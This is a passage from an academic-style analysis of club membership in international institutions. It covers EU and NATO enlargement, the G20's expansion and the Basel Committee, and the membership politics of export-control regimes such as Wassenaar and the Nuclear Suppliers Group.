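A government can follow a norm because it fears embarrassment or because it has come to believe in it. In *The politics of EU enlargement*, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier describe these as two logics of action, one based on consequences and the other on what seems appropriate. Socialization, the process by which states or officials adopt a group's norms as their own, leads to the second. Jeffrey Checkel, who edited a 2005 collection on socialization in Europe, identified three ways it can start. Officials may respond to rewards, play the role a setting expects of them, or be persuaded by others, and only persuasion requires a change of mind at the outset.

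Alexandra Gheciu's 2005 study of NATO, part of that collection, is the best-known case for persuasion. NATO ran courses and workshops for politicians, officers and civil servants in the Czech Republic and Romania on topics such as how elected governments control armies. She argues that many participants came to accept these liberal norms rather than merely reciting them to gain entry.

Schimmelfennig explains why members admitted applicants and Gheciu explains why applicants changed, so the two ideas mostly concern different people. They compete directly in explaining why members kept their word. Ulrich Sedelmeier thinks EU governments were sincere and trapped themselves, whereas Schimmelfennig thinks others trapped them.

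Private records would help to show whether ministers were entrapped into supporting a policy or converted to it. We would expect entrapped ministers to complain in private about the policy they praise in public, and converted ones to use the same arguments in both places. A second test is whether applicants keep their promises after they are admitted. Those that only wanted membership have less reason to do so, while converted ones should keep their promises even without monitoring.

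Hungary's record is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of membership on beliefs. Viktor Orbán was prime minister when the country joined NATO in 1999. After returning to office in 2010, he weakened the courts and the independent press and described his model as illiberal democracy. This is one leader in one country, however, and it is weak evidence about the officials whom Gheciu interviewed.

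Selection also makes it hard to tell whether NATO's teaching changed its new members' behaviour. If NATO's conditions kept out uncommitted countries, as Kydd supposes, the later good behaviour of those it admitted owes little to that teaching. Romania is a more useful test because it kept reforming after NATO turned it down in 1997. But Romania still hoped to join, so incentives can also explain its reforms.

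### Turkey and the record of vetoes

Entrapment should work best when an applicant meets the club's standards. Turkey has moved towards the EU's standards and later away from them. Its 1963 agreement with the Community held out the prospect of membership, and the EU recognized it as a candidate in 1999. Over the next few years its parliament abolished the death penalty and loosened restrictions on the Kurdish language, and in October 2005 the members opened negotiations despite Austrian resistance. Turkey's later slide towards authoritarian rule gave opponents of its membership a legitimate objection, and in 2018 the members declared the talks at a standstill. Turkey was still formally a candidate in late 2026.

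The sequence of events seems to fit Schimmelfennig's account, but the timing of the opposition does not. In 2004 Angela Merkel, then Germany's opposition leader, was already proposing a "privileged partnership" instead of membership. In early 2005 France changed its constitution to require referendums on future accessions. Both objections were made openly while Turkey was still reforming. Turkey was also large, poor and mostly Muslim, so explanations based on costs or cultural identity would predict the same stalemate.

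Sedelmeier tested the theory more broadly by listing formal vetoes against EU and NATO applicants, in a debate published as Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*. If the theory holds, a member that vetoes an applicant should either appeal to the club's norms or no longer share them. Of his 11 episodes, three fit the theory, four are unclear and four contradict it: Greece twice blocked North Macedonia over its name, Slovenia blocked Croatia over a maritime border, and France blocked North Macedonia while demanding changes to the enlargement process.

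Schimmelfennig replied that formal vetoes are rare and that members usually show opposition earlier and informally. He also argued that the norm of admitting liberal democracies took hold only gradually from the 1960s and that agreement on it broke down after 2005, when French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution. That accounts for many of the cases that don't fit the theory, but it also means that the theory applies mainly to about fifteen years after the Cold War, the period it was built to explain.

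### Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War. They applied together in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Finland joined in April 2023, but Turkey and Hungary delayed Sweden's entry until March 2024.

Finland and Sweden, which applied to join NATO in 2022, were stable democracies with capable armed forces. Most members were eager to admit them, so nobody needed to shame the majority into agreeing. Turkey and Hungary delayed, and appeals to allied values did not persuade them. Turkey demanded American F-16 fighters, progress on its EU bid and action against Kurdish militants. Its parliament ratified Sweden's entry in January 2024, and the United States approved the F-16 sale within days. Hungary ratified Sweden's entry in February, just after agreeing to buy four more Swedish fighters.

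Leuffen and colleagues disagree about whether the two vetoes support the theory. Sedelmeier thinks they do, because the theory predicts that governments that have abandoned liberal norms will ignore them. Thomas Risse thinks the vetoes show the theory's limits, because attempts at entrapment achieved nothing. Risse's reading is more useful for predicting what a club will do. When every member has a veto, a single government that does not care about its reputation can demand concessions in return for admitting a new member.

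Finland's entry also tests Kydd's argument. It more than doubled NATO's land border with Russia, but President Vladimir Putin said beforehand that Finnish and Swedish membership posed no immediate threat, and he objected mainly to any military infrastructure that might follow. If Russia feared NATO's territorial expansion above all, it should have reacted more strongly. Kydd's model is consistent with the mild reaction, since by 2022 there was little trust left to lose. In the example above, raising Russia's estimate from 70 to 80 per cent would change nothing, because cooperation had already ended at 30 per cent.

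### Ukraine and Moldova

For nearly two decades, the EU avoided promising Ukraine membership. After Dutch voters rejected its association agreement with Ukraine in 2016, the members added a text stating that the agreement did not offer a path to membership. Ukraine applied to join within a week of Russia's invasion in 2022, and Moldova applied days later. Both became candidates that June. In December 2023, EU leaders agreed to open membership talks with both countries, and the talks began in June 2024.

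In the same 2024 debate, Antoaneta Dimitrova argues that entrapment played a part. President Volodymyr Zelensky told the European Parliament that Ukraine was defending a European way of life, and EU leaders adopted his language. In 2023 Charles Michel, who chaired their summits, directly linked Russia's attack on freedom and democracy to the decision to make the two countries candidates. He also urged the EU to be ready for new members by 2030.

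Fear of Russia is the obvious alternative explanation for the EU's offer of membership to Ukraine. Dimitrova answers that the EU made no such offer after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and that the United States, Britain and Canada armed Ukraine without offering membership. Her second point is stronger, because the 2022 invasion was so much larger than the seizure of Crimea that it may have changed the members' interests as well as their arguments. The war probably created the opportunity, and Zelensky's appeals help to explain why the EU offered membership in addition to weapons and money.

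Schimmelfennig largely agrees with her but thinks the norm has shifted. The EU once rewarded countries for building liberal democracy at home, and it now also rewards them for resisting Russia. On one widely used index of liberal democracy, only Moldova among the countries now hoping to join came close to the level of Croatia, which joined in 2013. But if the norm can change to suit each new set of candidates, the theory is much less able to predict who will get in.

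Member states are again accepting enlargement in principle while resisting its costs. Poland was among Ukraine's strongest supporters, yet in September 2023 it banned Ukrainian grain to protect its farmers, as did Hungary and Slovakia. That December, Orbán threatened to block membership talks with Ukraine, then left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open them without him. The Commission had just released €10.2 billion in funds for Hungary that it had frozen over rule-of-law concerns. Moravcsik and Vachudova had predicted that the eastern states would use their vetoes to extract money after joining.

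In November 2025 the European Commission judged Ukraine and Moldova ready to start negotiating on the first groups of subjects, but Hungary blocked Ukraine's talks through the end of that year. Moldova's bid, which the members had handled together with Ukraine's, stalled too. Neither country had joined by December 2026.

NATO's record with Ukraine is the hardest case for the entrapment argument. At Bucharest in 2008, Germany and France opposed starting the formal process, so the allies instead declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members. They repeated the promise for years, and in July 2024 they called Ukraine's path "irreversible". Seven months later the American defence secretary said that membership was not a realistic outcome of peace talks. Edmond, in *Reimagining NATO Enlargement*, points out that the established criteria suit Ukraine and Georgia badly, because both have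 unresolved territorial disputes and face Russian opposition. The requirement to settle disputes helped Hungary and its neighbours make peace in the 1990s, but it now lets Russia obstruct an applicant by keeping a conflict going. Admitting Ukraine could also commit the allies to fight Russia, a far heavier burden than farm subsidies. The public promise has not outweighed that risk, and Ukraine was still outside NATO in December 2026, 18 years after Bucharest.

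## The G20 and the Basel Committee

The countries that joined the EU and NATO after the Cold War had little that the members urgently needed. China and India were in a stronger position in the autumn of 2008. A banking crisis that began in the United States had pushed the rich economies into recession, while China and India kept growing. Until then the G7's leaders had coordinated economic policy mostly among themselves, although their countries' share of world output had fallen from about two-thirds in 2000 to just over half.

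### Twenty leaders instead of seven

The G7's finance ministers founded the G20 in 1999, after a financial crisis spread from Thailand to Indonesia, South Korea, Russia and Brazil. It brought them together with the finance ministers and central bankers of the larger emerging economies. Its members were 19 countries and the EU. Two months after the American bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, President George W. Bush hosted the G20's heads of government in Washington for their first meeting as a group. In London in April 2009 they agreed to treble the lending resources of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to $750 billion. In Pittsburgh that September they declared the G20 their main forum for economic cooperation.

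The Washington summit also called on the bodies that write international financial rules to review their membership. The best known is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central bankers and supervisors agree how much capital banks should hold to absorb losses. Ten rich countries had founded it in 1974. By July 2009 three of these bodies had grown by more than half:

| Body | Members before | Members after | When it invited the newcomers |
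|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 13 | 27 | Seven in March 2009, seven in June |
| Financial Stability Forum, renamed the Financial Stability Board | 12 | 24, plus the European Commission | March 2009 |
| Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems | 14 | 23 | By July 2009 |

In March the Basel Committee (2009) invited Australia, Brazil, China, India, South Korea, Mexico and Russia, the seven largest economies still outside it. In June it added the five remaining G20 countries, as well as Hong Kong and Singapore. The Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems (2009) admitted nine central banks but not those of Argentina, Indonesia and Turkey.

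### Privileges in exchange for support

The political scientists Andreas Kruck and Bernhard Zangl call this co-optation, in which established powers give a rising state privileges inside an institution in return for its support. Both sides adjust, but the newcomer moves closer to the leadership without becoming an equal. In the G20's case, the G7 kept meeting separately.

Kruck and Zangl (2019), in *Trading privileges for support*, argue that established powers have reason to make such a deal only when the institution faces a serious challenge. The deal is more likely when the rising state accepts the institution's basic purpose and is "systemically relevant", meaning strong enough to destabilize the institution by itself and therefore essential to keeping it stable. Finally, the states that would lose from the deal must be unable to block it, or the two sides must be able to make it elsewhere.

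Suppose the established members lose 5 in influence by giving a rising state a seat. The state's support is worth 2 to them in ordinary times and 12 in a crisis. The state values the seat at 7 and loses 4 by giving support. In ordinary times the established members would lose 3 by the exchange, so they refuse. In a crisis they gain 7 and the state gains 3. When the crisis ends, the established members are again giving up 5 for something worth 2, and they would like to take the seat back or make it count for less.

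The example also suggests that a crisis is not necessary. If the established members lost only 1 by granting the seat, the exchange would suit them in ordinary times too. So it matters a good deal whether they can limit the privilege.

*The Adjustment of International Institutions to Global Power Shifts* (Kruck and Zangl, 2020) argues that rising states have the best prospects of winning concessions when they partly agree with the existing members. States that disagree fundamentally cannot reach a deal, and members need not offer concessions to states that agree completely, whose support they already have.

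Kruck and Zangl attribute the choice of the G20 to how easy it was to use. Switzerland and Singapore objected to being left out, but they had no veto. The G7 could have enlarged itself or founded a new group, but either would have meant arguing over which countries to include. Using the G20 finance ministers' existing membership list avoided that argument.

### Money, legitimacy or spillovers?

The simplest explanation for the 2008 enlargement is that the G7 needed the rising states' money and markets. China announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan ($586 billion) on 9 November 2008, just before the Washington summit, and it helped to hold up world demand. But China's export orders were collapsing, which gave it strong reasons of its own to act, so it probably did not adopt the stimulus in return for a seat. In 2009 China offered the IMF up to $50 billion, and Brazil, Russia and India offered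 $10 billion each. This money was useful but not obviously essential, since Japan alone had promised $100 billion.

Money explains when the G20 summits began better than it explains who was invited. Argentina, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey received seats despite having little to lend, while Norway and Switzerland offered loans and received none. The list dated from 1999, when the G7 wanted to talk to countries where financial crises might start or spread.

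Legitimacy was also a motive. The crisis had begun under American and European regulators, which made it harder for their governments to keep writing the rules alone. The leaders who met in Washington said that the IMF and the World Bank should reflect countries' changing economic weight, partly to make both institutions more legitimate. But Knaack (2017) notes in *An Unlikely Champion of Global Finance* that the leading powers resisted attempts to make the United Nations an important forum for the crisis. A club of twenty was more representative than the G7 and much easier to steer than the General Assembly.

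The officials who enlarged the financial bodies spoke mostly about effectiveness. Nout Wellink, who chaired the Basel Committee, said more members would help it strengthen regulation worldwide, and he cited the G20 leaders' call. According to Investment Executive, the Financial Stability Forum said a broader membership would help it contribute to reform. Officials would probably have said much the same whatever their motive. The order of the invitations, which followed economic size in March and G20 membership in June, is better evidence of motive.

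The order of admission counts against the idea that the Basel Committee enlarged mainly because it feared spillovers from the newcomers' banks. The fear would have been reasonable in principle. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* explains that common standards stop countries from competing for business through lax regulation, and Kruck and Zangl describe China as a potential spoiler because its banks were growing fast while it applied the standards slowly. But Knaack notes that China's financial market was small and had few cross-border links. Hong Kong and Singapore, two of the world's main centres of cross-border banking, had to wait until June, after Mexico and India. And the damage in 2008 came from the existing members' banks.

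China's later conduct looks like a success for co-optation. In 2010 the Committee finished Basel III, a new set of standards that raised the required level of the safest kind of capital from 2 to 7 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. China's own rules were stricter and took effect sooner. Kruck and Zangl attribute this to China's membership of the Committee. Knaack, on whose research they rely, gives other reasons: Chinese banks could meet the standard cheaply, some officials wanted to rein in lending after the stimulus, and banks and regulators both wanted a better reputation abroad. Of the other developing countries that had been given seats on the Committee, only India also went beyond the standard.

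Governments want a good reputation partly because exclusion puts them at a disadvantage. When a bank from a country outside the Committee wants to open in a member country, the member's regulator must first check that the bank is adequately supervised at home. Governments therefore had reason to follow the Basel rules before they had any say in them, much as they follow FATF's.

The Committee doubled in size and then agreed on stricter rules by consensus, contrary to what Bearce and colleagues' work on GATT would suggest. The crisis had made every regulator more willing to be strict, and the newcomers, who had less supervisory experience than the founders, largely supported the reforms. The strongest pressure on the standards has since come from a founder, the United States. Davies (2025), in *Basel consensus reforms under pressure by US banks*, described an increasingly obvious American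 break from Basel III, even as the country joined the other members in calling for its full implementation.

### Good alternatives and fast adjustment

Phillip Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* offers a different account of why some institutions adjust faster than others. It compares institutions to firms, which must respond to customers who can go elsewhere. Many kinds of donor, including single governments and private foundations, can give development aid effectively, so a dissatisfied member of an aid institution can credibly threaten to leave. Lending in a financial crisis works better through one body that watches every country, can raise large sums quickly and can take the blame for unpopular conditions, so a dissatisfied member has no good alternative.

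The World Bank, which finances development, and the IMF, which lends in crises, make a useful comparison because they have the same founders and nearly the same members and voting systems. Japan began pressing both for more influence in the early 1980s and threatened to withhold money. It got what it wanted much sooner at the World Bank. *Explaining Institutional Change*, Lipscy's earlier article, uses the same pair to test the argument statistically. Leaving does not always bring quick results. The United States announced its withdrawal from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984, but serious reform there began only in 1999.

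Lipscy's theory fits the IMF after 2008, where a voting reform agreed in 2010 took effect only in 2016. It fits the Basel Committee less well, because the Committee enlarged within months even though China had no good alternative to it. Regulators in London and New York would not have accepted a rival Chinese standard. A likely reason for the faster change is that existing members had less to lose. IMF votes are shares of a fixed total, so China's share can grow only if other members' shares shrink, but China could join the Basel Committee without taking a seat from an existing member such as Belgium.

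Lipscy's argument also explains more about differences between institutions than about timing. By 2009, China's economy had been growing fast for three decades, and its alternatives had not suddenly improved. The crisis explains why the change came then.

### Why the G20 stopped at twenty

The G20 has no treaty and no formal entry criteria. Its 1999 membership list was partly arbitrary: in 2008, Poland and Norway had larger economies than South Africa. Admitting one such country would have made it hard to refuse others, and a larger membership could fill leaders' meetings with prepared speeches, making them less useful. The G20 has therefore invited guests instead of admitting members. Spain attends every summit as a guest. Singapore organized about thirty excluded states into a group that lobbied the G20, and Singapore became a frequent guest.

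The G20 added only one member in its first 27 years, the African Union, which represents 55 states and was admitted at the New Delhi summit of September 2023. Co-optation theory does not predict this, because the African Union could not have destabilized the G20 and had no large sum to lend. Legitimacy explains more, because Africa had one member country out of 19, and the EU's seat made it awkward to refuse another continental body. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister and that year's host, wanted to be seen as speaking for poorer countries, and neither the United States nor China wanted to be the one to refuse Africa. Admitting the African Union also answered the claims of 55 governments with a single seat.

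The G7 survived although the G20 had taken over its main job. Kruck and Zangl see this as the established powers reclaiming control once the crisis had passed, as in the example where support is worth only 2 again. The G7 could not abolish the G20, so its members put more of their effort back into their own group. The G7 also survived because its members agree on more than the G20's do. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they coordinated sanctions and a price cap on Russian oil, which the G20 could not have done with Russia as a member.

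### How a club shrinks

Western leaders brought Russia into the smaller group, which became the G8, in 1997 and 1998, partly to soften its objections to NATO's enlargement. In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the other seven members unanimously suspended it and cancelled their plans to meet in Sochi. None of them needed Russia's vote or money to run the group, and Russia has not returned.

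The same month, Australia, which was to host the G20 summit in Brisbane, raised the possibility of excluding President Vladimir Putin. The foreign ministers of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa replied that no single member could decide who belonged, and Putin attended.

Donald Trump's second administration ignored that principle when the United States became host for 2026. Trump had boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg, accusing South Africa of persecuting its white minority. South African leaders then refused to hand over the presidency to an official from the local American embassy. Days later Trump announced that South Africa would not be invited to the next summit, at his golf club near Miami. The Associated Press noted that the claim that South Africa was allowing a genocide of white farmers is baseless (*Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the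 G20 summit*, Naharnet, 2026).

In June 2026 South Africa's envoy to India, Anil Sooklal, repeated the 2014 argument (ANI's *South Africa Envoy Criticizes US Over G20 Exclusion* (2026)). Several other members also disagreed with the decision to exclude South Africa, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, urged the Americans to reconsider. They did not, and by late October South Africa had stopped pressing. Its ambassador in Washington said it had moved on and was talking to Britain, the host for 2027 (Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026)). On 7 December, a week before the summit of 14 and 15 December, President Cyril Ramaphosa and his officials were still barred. South Africa says it remains a full member and will attend the summit in Britain.

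South Africa's exclusion had little to do with a shift in power, since its small economy would have been a reason to leave it out long before. The membership rule was also applied inconsistently. When Ukraine's president objected to Putin's invitation, a Trump adviser answered that Ukraine was not a member. But Averre (2026), in *The Rules of Trump's G20 Depend on Who's Asking*, listed Azerbaijan, Qatar, Vietnam and other non-members among the guests. The heads of the IMF, the World Bank and the UN were not on the guest list (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026, *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*).

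The G20's host controls invitations for a year, and it can more easily leave a country out than make one a permanent member. The United States invited Poland, now one of the world's twenty largest economies, to take part as a guest in G20 meetings at every level in 2026, and wants it to become a member. Because the G20 works by consensus, Poland's membership would need the agreement of the other members, including South Africa.

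## Export-control regimes

The G20 can do without Poland or Norway because neither can undo what the others agree. Export-control regimes are more vulnerable to outsiders, since a single seller outside the regime may supply the buyers its members refuse. Members draw up common lists of sensitive goods, such as rocket engines or the chemicals used to make nerve gas, and each member requires its own firms to get a licence before exporting them. Many of the goods are dual-use, with both civilian and military uses.

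### How one outsider defeats a cartel

Suppose the members of a supplier cartel refuse to sell a machine to ten buyers, and each sale would have earned their firms $1 million in profit. One state outside the cartel makes an equally good machine and can supply four of the ten. The members' firms give up $4 million on buyers who get the machine anyway and $6 million on buyers who go without. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* gives two reasons for the United States to coordinate its controls: to keep buyers from getting the goods elsewhere, and to keep American exporters from losing business to rivals who are freer to sell.

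The effectiveness of export controls depends on the non-member best able to supply the machine. Non-members that cannot supply it have no effect, however many there are. If the best-placed supplier joins and stops selling, the next-best becomes the limit, and if it could serve three of the ten buyers, the controls fail for those three. Members should therefore keep recruiting suppliers until those left outside could serve almost nobody, and then stop. A state with a busy port can matter as much as a manufacturer, because buyers can order through it.

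Each new member also makes agreement harder. The four current regimes decide by consensus, so any member can block an addition to the control list or the entry of another state. Suppose each member has an independent 2 per cent chance of opposing any given proposal. With seven members, 87 per cent of proposals pass, and with 42 members only 43 per cent do. If one of the 42 instead opposes half of all proposals, the figure drops to 22 per cent. Real clubs do better because members often bargain their way past objections, but one hostile member can still obstruct as much as dozens of ordinary ones.

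The hardest applicant to decide on is a state that is able to supply the controlled goods but that the members do not trust. It can sell to the buyers they refuse if they keep it out, but if they admit it, it might continue those sales and also veto new controls.

| Body | Goods controlled | Founding members | Latest number | Last state admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Military and dual-use goods for the Soviet bloc | 11 by 1950 | 17 before it closed in 1994 | Australia, 1989 |
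| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear materials and equipment | 7 in 1975 | 48 | Serbia, 2013 |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological weapons ingredients and equipment | 15 and the European Commission in 1985 | 42 and the EU | India, 2018 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, drones and their parts | 7 in 1987 | 35 | India, 2016 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 33 in 1996 | 42 | India, 2017 |

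### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began in 1949 as an informal understanding among the United States and its allies to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. It had 15 members by 1953 and then added only Spain, in 1985, and Australia, in 1989, according to the accession dates in Fan, Handley and Limão's *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports* (2026).

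Membership depended on military alliances. All the members except Japan and Australia were in NATO, and those two had security treaties with the United States. Luxembourg was a member, but neutral Sweden and Switzerland were not, despite their advanced engineering industries. This left a gap like the one in the example, and in the 1980s American officials pressed the neutral states to adopt similar controls in return for access to American technology. The United States had used threats from the start. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* (2026) recounts that a 1951 law threatened to end American aid to any country that allowed controlled goods to reach the Soviet bloc.

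*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of what CoCom implies for controls on China, argues that such regimes grow over time and that growth weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. CoCom offers little evidence for this, because its membership barely grew after 1953. The study's other lesson, that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies despite the controls, is easier to support. In the best-known breach, a Japanese and a Norwegian company supplied equipment in the early 1980s that helped Soviet shipyards make quieter submarine propellers. Both companies came from member states, so admitting every supplier country to CoCom would not have prevented the breach.

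After the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom had no target. According to the Elcano Royal Institute (2024), its members agreed in 1992 to open participation to Central European and former Soviet countries. They disbanded CoCom in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with almost twice as many members, including Russia.

James Lewis, in CEPA's *The MATCH Act and Multilateral Cooperation*, describes Russia's entry as part of a wider American effort to bring the former communist states into a cooperative order. He writes that China was still a small enough producer to leave out. Russia was also one of the world's largest arms exporters, so both its capability and Western policy favored its entry. But trust was limited, and American officials had first sought a promise that Russia would stop selling arms to Iran, which Moscow gave in 1995 and withdrew in 2000.

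Wassenaar also reversed the effect of a veto. Under CoCom, members had to agree unanimously before one of them could make a controlled sale to the Soviet bloc, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* explains, so one objector could stop an export. Under Wassenaar, each government decides on its own licences, but everyone must agree before an item goes on the control list, so one objector can stop a control. The unanimity rule therefore makes Wassenaar more permissive than CoCom, and a distrusted member does far more harm in it.

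### Controls agreed around Russia

Russia has used its veto heavily since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technology, and it has prevented agreement on the choice of chairs and on public statements. Brockmann and Héau note in *The multilateral export control regimes* that Brazil chaired the missile and nuclear regimes at overlapping times in 2023 because Russia would accept so few candidates.

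The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot expel Russia. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the arrangement has no expulsion procedure and that any decision to expel Russia would need Russia's vote. The other 41 members could form a new body, but many countries' laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, and European governments did not want a club that openly targeted China.

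Some Wassenaar members have instead adopted the blocked controls on their own. In March 2023 the Dutch government announced controls on advanced chipmaking machines, expecting that Russia might veto them at Wassenaar. France, Britain, Canada, Spain and others followed with national controls on quantum computers or chips in 2024. That September the United States began to waive its licence requirement for exports of 24 technologies to countries with equivalent controls. Nine European countries, Japan and Australia qualified for at least some of these waivers. India, a Wassenaar member, was not among them.

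According to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, a growing number of states adopted controls in 2025 that Russia had vetoed. In September 2026 the European Commission added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to the EU's export-control list. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the update covered items the regimes had agreed on and further commitments that EU members had accepted within Wassenaar.

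The veto therefore harms the members less than the simple example suggests. They treat the common list as a minimum and can also control technologies that are not on it, so Russia can delay a common rule but cannot stop the other 41 governments from adopting the same controls. The members still use Wassenaar's meetings to discuss what the controls should cover.

Working around a member is slower than deciding together, and the resulting controls are less uniform. In 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. According to Just Security, Chinese firms stockpiled older Dutch models before the Netherlands required export licences for them in September 2024, then used them to make more advanced chips than the machines were designed for. Russia had no part in that delay, but members leave such openings whenever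 they act on separate national timetables.

Russia can also block new members, and in this case the other members cannot work around it. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reported that Montenegro's bid to join Wassenaar had failed to win consensus. One member has also blocked Albania, though the European Commission did not say which. Both applicants belong to NATO.

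### China and India apply

The G7 governments founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Its members agreed almost never to export complete missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and to license smaller systems and components case by case. Membership grew from seven to 25 in the first ten years, but only India has joined since 2004.

China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in July 2004. It made and exported missiles, so a regime that depends on including suppliers needed it as a member. SpaceNews noted the argument that admitting an active rocket exporter to an exporters' cartel would be a logical step. The members failed to agree on China's admission that October and did not formally consider it at their next annual meeting.

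The United States objected that China did not enforce its own rules. Arms Control Today's *Missile Control Regime Focuses on Iran, NK* reported in 2006 that the United States had imposed 50 sanctions on 25 Chinese entities over dealings with Iran since 2001. If those dealings had continued after China joined, the members would have given China a veto without gaining any extra coverage.

Distrust of China's export record does not fully explain why the Missile Technology Control Regime did not admit it when it applied in 2004, because Russia was already a member and had a similar record. In 2005 the US State Department accused Russian entities of supplying missile technology to China, India and Iran. Western governments had admitted Russia in 1995, when they hoped to bring it into their institutions, and could not remove it afterwards. By 2004 they had less reason to do the same for China.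 Political relations at the time of application seem to have affected how much misconduct they would tolerate.

China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the same year that it applied to the missile regime. Supporters in the Bush administration thought China's nuclear export controls had improved enough, though the Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* reported that John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, and some Pentagon officials privately disagreed. A state's record can evidently be good enough for one regime and not for another. China also applied to Wassenaar and the Australia Group. Those bids stalled over the same proliferation worries, according to SIPRI, and China then lost interest.

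China could veto India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the other three export-control regimes, because it was not a member of them. Members founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974, and India has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After India reached a civil nuclear agreement with the United States, Washington backed its entry to all four regimes. India joined the missile regime in June 2016, Wassenaar in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. It had the same industries, export laws and American backing when it applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but China blocked it at the group's meeting in Seoul, just before India entered the missile regime, as Zee News reported in *After NSG setback, India joins Missile Technology Control Regime as full member*.

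China had a principled objection to India joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, since nearly all members had joined after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But India joined the three other regimes with the support of the United States, their strongest member, and China belonged to none of them. Italy reportedly held up India's entry to the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2015 over an unrelated dispute about two Italian marines accused of killing Indian fishermen.

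India can buy reactors and uranium without belonging to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because in 2008 the group exempted India from the ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept full international inspection. But India still has no say in the group's rules, including any rule about admitting Pakistan, which applied to join in 2016.

Countries did not need a missile industry to join the missile regime, and having one did not guarantee entry. Luxembourg and Iceland joined in the early 1990s without missile industries. In 2006 China and eleven other countries were waiting to join, and none has been admitted since. Nine of the eleven are now EU members. *Do Export Control Regimes Have Members They Really Need?*, a 2004 study of the missile and nuclear regimes, found that many members had nothing relevant to export and argued that including them alongside suppliers was counterproductive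 when decisions required consensus. It recommended admitting only active exporters. Keeping the eleven out roughly fits that advice, but China, the active exporter, also remained outside.

### The Australia Group and rule-following from outside

Australia called the first meeting of the Australia Group in 1985, after a United Nations investigation found that Iraq had made chemical weapons with materials from several Western states. The group has written membership criteria. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) explains that an applicant must make, export or transship the goods the group controls. The applicant must also have working export controls and belong to the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Members promise not to undercut one another, so before approving a sale, a member must consult any other member that has refused a similar one.

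Every EU country belongs to the group, including small ones such as Malta and Cyprus. Their membership makes more sense for a group of suppliers than their industries suggest, because goods move freely within the EU's single market. If an EU country with weak controls were outside the group, a buyer could have a controlled chemical sent there from Germany and then exported. The missile regime's members did not apply the same reasoning, since nine EU countries are outside it.

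The Australia Group is the only one of the four regimes without Russia. It has 43 participants, more than the Missile Technology Control Regime, yet Brockmann finds that it has been the most consistent in agreeing changes to its control lists. This suggests that the number of members with a veto matters less than whether any of them wants to use it. Even so, the group has made no major reform in ten years.

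Members of all the regimes want more states to follow their rules than they want to let in. In 2014 the missile regime and the Australia Group each set up a formal procedure for adherents, states that promise to apply the guidelines and lists but have no vote. In the worked example, an outsider that adheres stops serving the four buyers, so the members appear to get wider coverage without giving another state a veto.

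Few states have become formal adherents. The missile regime has four (Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia), all of which had applied for full membership by 2006. Kazakhstan was the Australia Group's only adherent for ten years, until Albania and Montenegro also became adherents in 2025, according to doc.surf's *Australia Group*. Brockmann suggests that governments see adherence as second-class membership and dislike limiting their freedom for little in return. Adherents receive briefings and technical help, but the Australia Group has ruled out promoting them to members automatically.

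Many more countries copy the lists without declaring anything. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel apply controls similar to Wassenaar's. Since 2004 a Security Council resolution has required every state to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction, and copying an existing list is the easiest way to comply. Export-control members set standards for outsiders much as the money-laundering task force does, but they have no equivalent of its grey list and do not check whether adherents do what they promised. An unverified promise does not always satisfy members. China agreed to apply the missile guidelines, but American officials opposed its membership because they doubted that it did.

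Excluded states also dispute the regimes' right to set these standards. In three UN General Assembly resolutions it sponsored, China complained that export controls deny developing countries technology for peaceful uses. Such complaints have changed the Australia Group's outreach more than its membership. Its members have responded by publicizing the group more and briefing about 50 countries a year, but they have admitted only two states since 2007.

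### What membership does to trade

Joining an export-control regime should reduce a country's exports, since it has to refuse some buyers, but Fan and colleagues found that it also raises trade among members. They used a gravity model to compare trade between pairs of countries in the same regime with trade between other pairs from 1965 to 2010. Shared membership was associated with sizable increases in trade, similar to those from a preferential trade agreement, although the size varied by regime.

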